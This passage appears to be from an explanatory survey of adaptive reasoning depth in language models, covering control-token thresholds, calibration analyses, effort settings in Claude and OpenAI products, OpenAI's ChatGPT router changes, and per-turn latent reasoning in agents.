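*Think Fast and Slow* (2026) tests an agent that picks one of four reasoning depths at each step. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, its Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded 92.5% of the time with about 1,740 tokens. Agents trained to use a single depth succeeded 76.5% of the time with 357 tokens at the shallowest level and 86.5% with 4,641 at the deepest. A random mixture of those two agents that also used 1,740 tokens would succeed about 80% of the time, so choosing the depth at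 each step seems to help considerably here. But ALFWorld is small and orderly, and its routine steps may be much easier to recognise than those in programming or web browsing.

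## Adjusting the choice after training and in deployed models

A short premium sets one trade-off between accuracy and tokens, and the trained model applies it for everyone. A company that answers millions of routine questions and a student stuck on a proof would probably want different trade-offs. Retraining for each would be expensive, so it helps to have a setting they can change while the model is in use.

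### A threshold on the control token

A model with a control token already has such a setting. Before it writes anything else, it gives the short mode a probability, $p_{\text{short}}(x)$. Kim and colleagues compare that probability with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{mode}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{short} & p_{\text{short}}(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{long} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Always taking the more probable of two control tokens is the same as choosing the short mode when its token's probability exceeds a threshold of $\tau=0.5$. A higher threshold sends fewer questions to the short mode. The short token's logit must exceed the other's by $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is 1.10 at $\tau=0.75$. Adjusting the threshold changes how many questions get a short answer, but not the order in which they switch modes.

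Kim and colleagues tried two thresholds on MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Setting | Short mode: questions, accuracy | Long mode: questions, accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 500, 83.6% | 83.6% |
| τ = 0.75 | 62, 93.6% | 438, 82.4% | 83.8% |
| τ = 0.70 | 155, 89.7% | 345, 78.8% | 82.2% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model gets 419 questions right, one more than when it always reasons, so the 62 short answers cause no measurable loss of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 moves another 93 questions to the short mode. If both rows use the same responses, the long mode had solved 89 of those 93 and the short mode solves 81, a loss of nearly nine percentage points on the questions that moved. For those questions, AdaptThink's reward would favor the long mode at $\delta=0.05$ and the short mode at $\delta=0.1$. Small changes to the threshold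 also affect many questions, since almost a fifth of the benchmark lies between 0.70 and 0.75.

Kim and colleagues sort the remaining errors by whether the other mode would have succeeded. At 0.75 they count 4 questions that wrongly went to the short mode, 77 that wrongly went to the long mode, and none that both modes fail. They conclude that the model errs on the side of caution, but 4 and 77 are just the numbers of wrong answers in each mode. If the classification were right, a 1.5B model could solve all 500 problems in one mode or the other. Both modes would probably fail on many of the 77, in which case the counts don't show that the model is cautious.

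### How well the probability ranks questions

How well a threshold on $p_{\text{short}}$ works depends on how well that probability predicts correctness. Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by grouping questions into ten bins by $p_{\text{short}}$ and comparing each bin's average probability with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. The probability tends to rise with correctness, but only weakly, and the relationship varies between datasets. On AIME 2025 most questions had a low $p_{\text{short}}$, while on MATH-500 the values were more spread out.

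Calibration is an odd standard for a control token, however. If both modes solve a question 60% of the time, the model should choose the short mode with certainty, and a calibration test would count that as overconfidence. For a threshold to be useful, a high $p_{\text{short}}$ needs to pick out questions on which long reasoning adds little.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check. They varied the threshold on Qwen3-8B after Root-token Policy Optimization, which trains only the control token. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.90 increased the think rate from 38.1% to 60.0% and average accuracy in mathematics from 60.8% to 63.0%. The same model scores 42.6% when forced into the short mode and 77.3% when forced into the long mode. From these figures one can work out how much long reasoning adds in each band of probability:

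| Probability of the short mode | Share of questions | Gain from reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 38% | 48 points |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 7% | 18 points |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 8% | 7 points |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8% | 6 points |
| 0.90 and above | 40% | 36 points |

(The shares give each of the three benchmarks equal weight, so AIME makes up two-thirds of the total.)

The ranking works as it should up to a threshold of 0.90. Above that it fails badly, because the questions on which the model is surest of the short mode would gain about as much from a trace as the average question. No threshold in the range Kim and colleagues tested recovers the 14 points of accuracy still missing at 0.90, although the trade-off is smooth and monotonic within that range, as they report. The threshold helps even less in code and science, where accuracy rose from 44.2% to 46.0% over the same range, compared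 with 53.8% for the long mode alone.

Kim and colleagues advise choosing the threshold, or a different training checkpoint, separately for each dataset. This requires first running both modes on a sample of one's own questions.

### Effort levels in Claude

Users of commercial models usually can't apply a threshold of this kind. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for instance, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Providers offer named effort levels instead.

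Older Claude models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, reason before answering only if the developer turns thinking on and sets a token budget for it. Newer ones use adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model determines on each request whether to think and how much, so a simple factual question may get an answer with no thinking block. The developer can choose among up to five effort levels, from low to max, and the default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", and even the highest level doesn't guarantee a thinking block. The only strict limit is a cap on all output tokens, which cuts off the response when reached.

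Whether developers can turn off thinking depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject any request to turn it off, though they may skip it on their own. Haiku 5.5 accepts the request at high effort or below. With Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off only the thinking that comes before the response.

Forcing the short mode has side effects that a mathematics benchmark would not measure. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the call never runs. Haiku 5.5 may skip a necessary tool call if the developer also asks for JSON output.

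Instructions in the prompt also influence how often Claude thinks, but Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording. Telling Haiku 5.5 to answer directly doesn't reliably reduce thinking.

Hallie (2026), who works at Anthropic, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the effort level is sent to the model as part of the request, and that the model learned during training how to behave at each level. The effort level affects the model's reasoning, how many files it reads and how much it checks its work. Hallie also says that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective.

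An effort level is therefore an input, like the mode labels that users put in Qwen3's prompts. The model decides separately whether to think, and Hallie describes no reward, training data or control token for that decision. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, states that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed budget. Amazon sells this service, and its claim compares two ways of allowing thinking, so even if true it wouldn't show how well the model judges when to skip thinking.

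### OpenAI's router and the return to user choice

OpenAI's system looks much like Anthropic's to developers. The effort setting guides how much the model reasons, and OpenAI says its models also adapt within each level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Developers can turn reasoning off with the setting "none" in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. So neither company lets developers turn reasoning off in its strongest public model.

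OpenAI has moved away from automatic choice in ChatGPT. GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a router that sent harder questions to a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI then removed the router for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan on December 11, 2025, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

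OpenAI said the reason was that these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder points out that the extra reasoning was also expensive. For safety, the router also sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 it became an option they could turn on or off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). With GPT-5.5, the fast Instant setting could still switch to the reasoning model for complex requests (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*). GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on October 7, and its Instant setting no longer switches on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI notes that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't change the reasoning level either.

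This returns the choice to users without returning to separate models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses another. The episode is weak evidence about learned control tokens, because it concerned a router between models, and cost and user habits both contributed to the router's removal.

OpenAI also changes how long a model thinks at a given setting, so users can get less reasoning without changing the setting. On January 10, 2026, it reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings after finding that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4.

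### Google, DeepSeek and Qwen

Effort levels have spread to other companies' models. T-Systems, a German company that hosts models for business customers, lists low, medium and high for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it lists eight levels, from none to max. These are the host's settings and may not match the makers' own. For example, T-Systems also lists "none" for Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic says thinking can't be turned off on that model. The list also doesn't show how Google or DeepSeek trained their models to respond to these settings.

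Alibaba's Qwen3 combined two modes in one model, one for reasoning at length and one for answering briefly. A later release included Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always reasons. Qwen3.5-9B again lets the user switch between the two modes.

### Choosing a mode at every turn

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so a single effort level for the whole task is crude. Developers can change the level partway through, but this can be costly. Providers cache the part of a conversation the model has already processed, and Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level invalidates the cache. In Anthropic's example, going from medium to low effort meant processing 3,546 cached tokens again. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way to change effort during a conversation without invalidating the cache.

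*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (June 2026) trains an agent to choose at every turn between written reasoning and a latent block, which is four steps of internal computation that produce no text. To teach the latent mode, the method takes successful runs by the original agent, replaces each stretch of written reasoning with a latent block, and trains the model to produce the same next action. A short warm-up then assigns turns to the two modes at random, before GRPO trains the agent to choose between them.

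If $f$ is the share of turns in a run that use the latent mode, the main part of the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1+0.3f & \text{correct}\\ -0.3f & \text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

Fully latent runs earn the same average reward as fully written ones when their accuracy is $(q+0.3)/1.6$, where $q$ is the accuracy with written reasoning. That is 81% if written reasoning always succeeds and 50% if it succeeds half of the time. On harder tasks, where written reasoning succeeds less than half of the time, latent runs have to be more accurate than written ones to earn the same reward. A second term, which fades during training, rewards runs whose mix of modes differs from the group's average to prevent an early collapse.

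If a run succeeds with one written plan followed by five latent turns, GRPO reinforces all six choices equally, even if only the plan mattered. Training has to compare many runs to teach the model which turns need written reasoning.

The results below give accuracy and generated tokens per task. The search agents answer questions by looking up Wikipedia passages, and the tool-use model has to produce the correct function calls.

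| Task and model size | Original, always written | Always latent | Choice at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B | 38.2%, 154 | 37.3%, 94 | 38.4%, 120 |
| Search, 7B | 42.7%, 236 | 40.5%, 112 | 41.7%, 133 |
| Tool use, 4B | 86.1%, 760 | 88.8%, 87 | 89.2%, 117 |

Most of the saving comes from the latent mode. Choosing at every turn is 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate than always using the latent mode, and uses 21 to 30 more tokens. On the search tasks, choosing is less than a point better than a random mixture of the first two columns with the same token count. The model that chooses was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the always-latent model was not, so even this small gain may not come from the choice.

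On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the 7B agent used the latent mode on 44% of first turns, 75% of second turns and 93% from the fifth turn on. The paper attributes the lower share on first turns to planning, since the agent has to break the question down before its first search. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Claude, which typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a user's message and can skip it in later requests that only process tool results.

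The pattern doesn't hold on Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, where the agent used the latent mode on 75% of first turns but only 39% of second turns. The choice also doesn't follow difficulty closely across benchmarks. The agent solved only 18.4% of MuSiQue, the hardest of the six, yet it used the latent mode on 83% of turns there.

A latent turn also leaves no reasoning to inspect. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* recommends monitoring the agent's actions, and keeping written reasoning or additional logs where the stakes are high.
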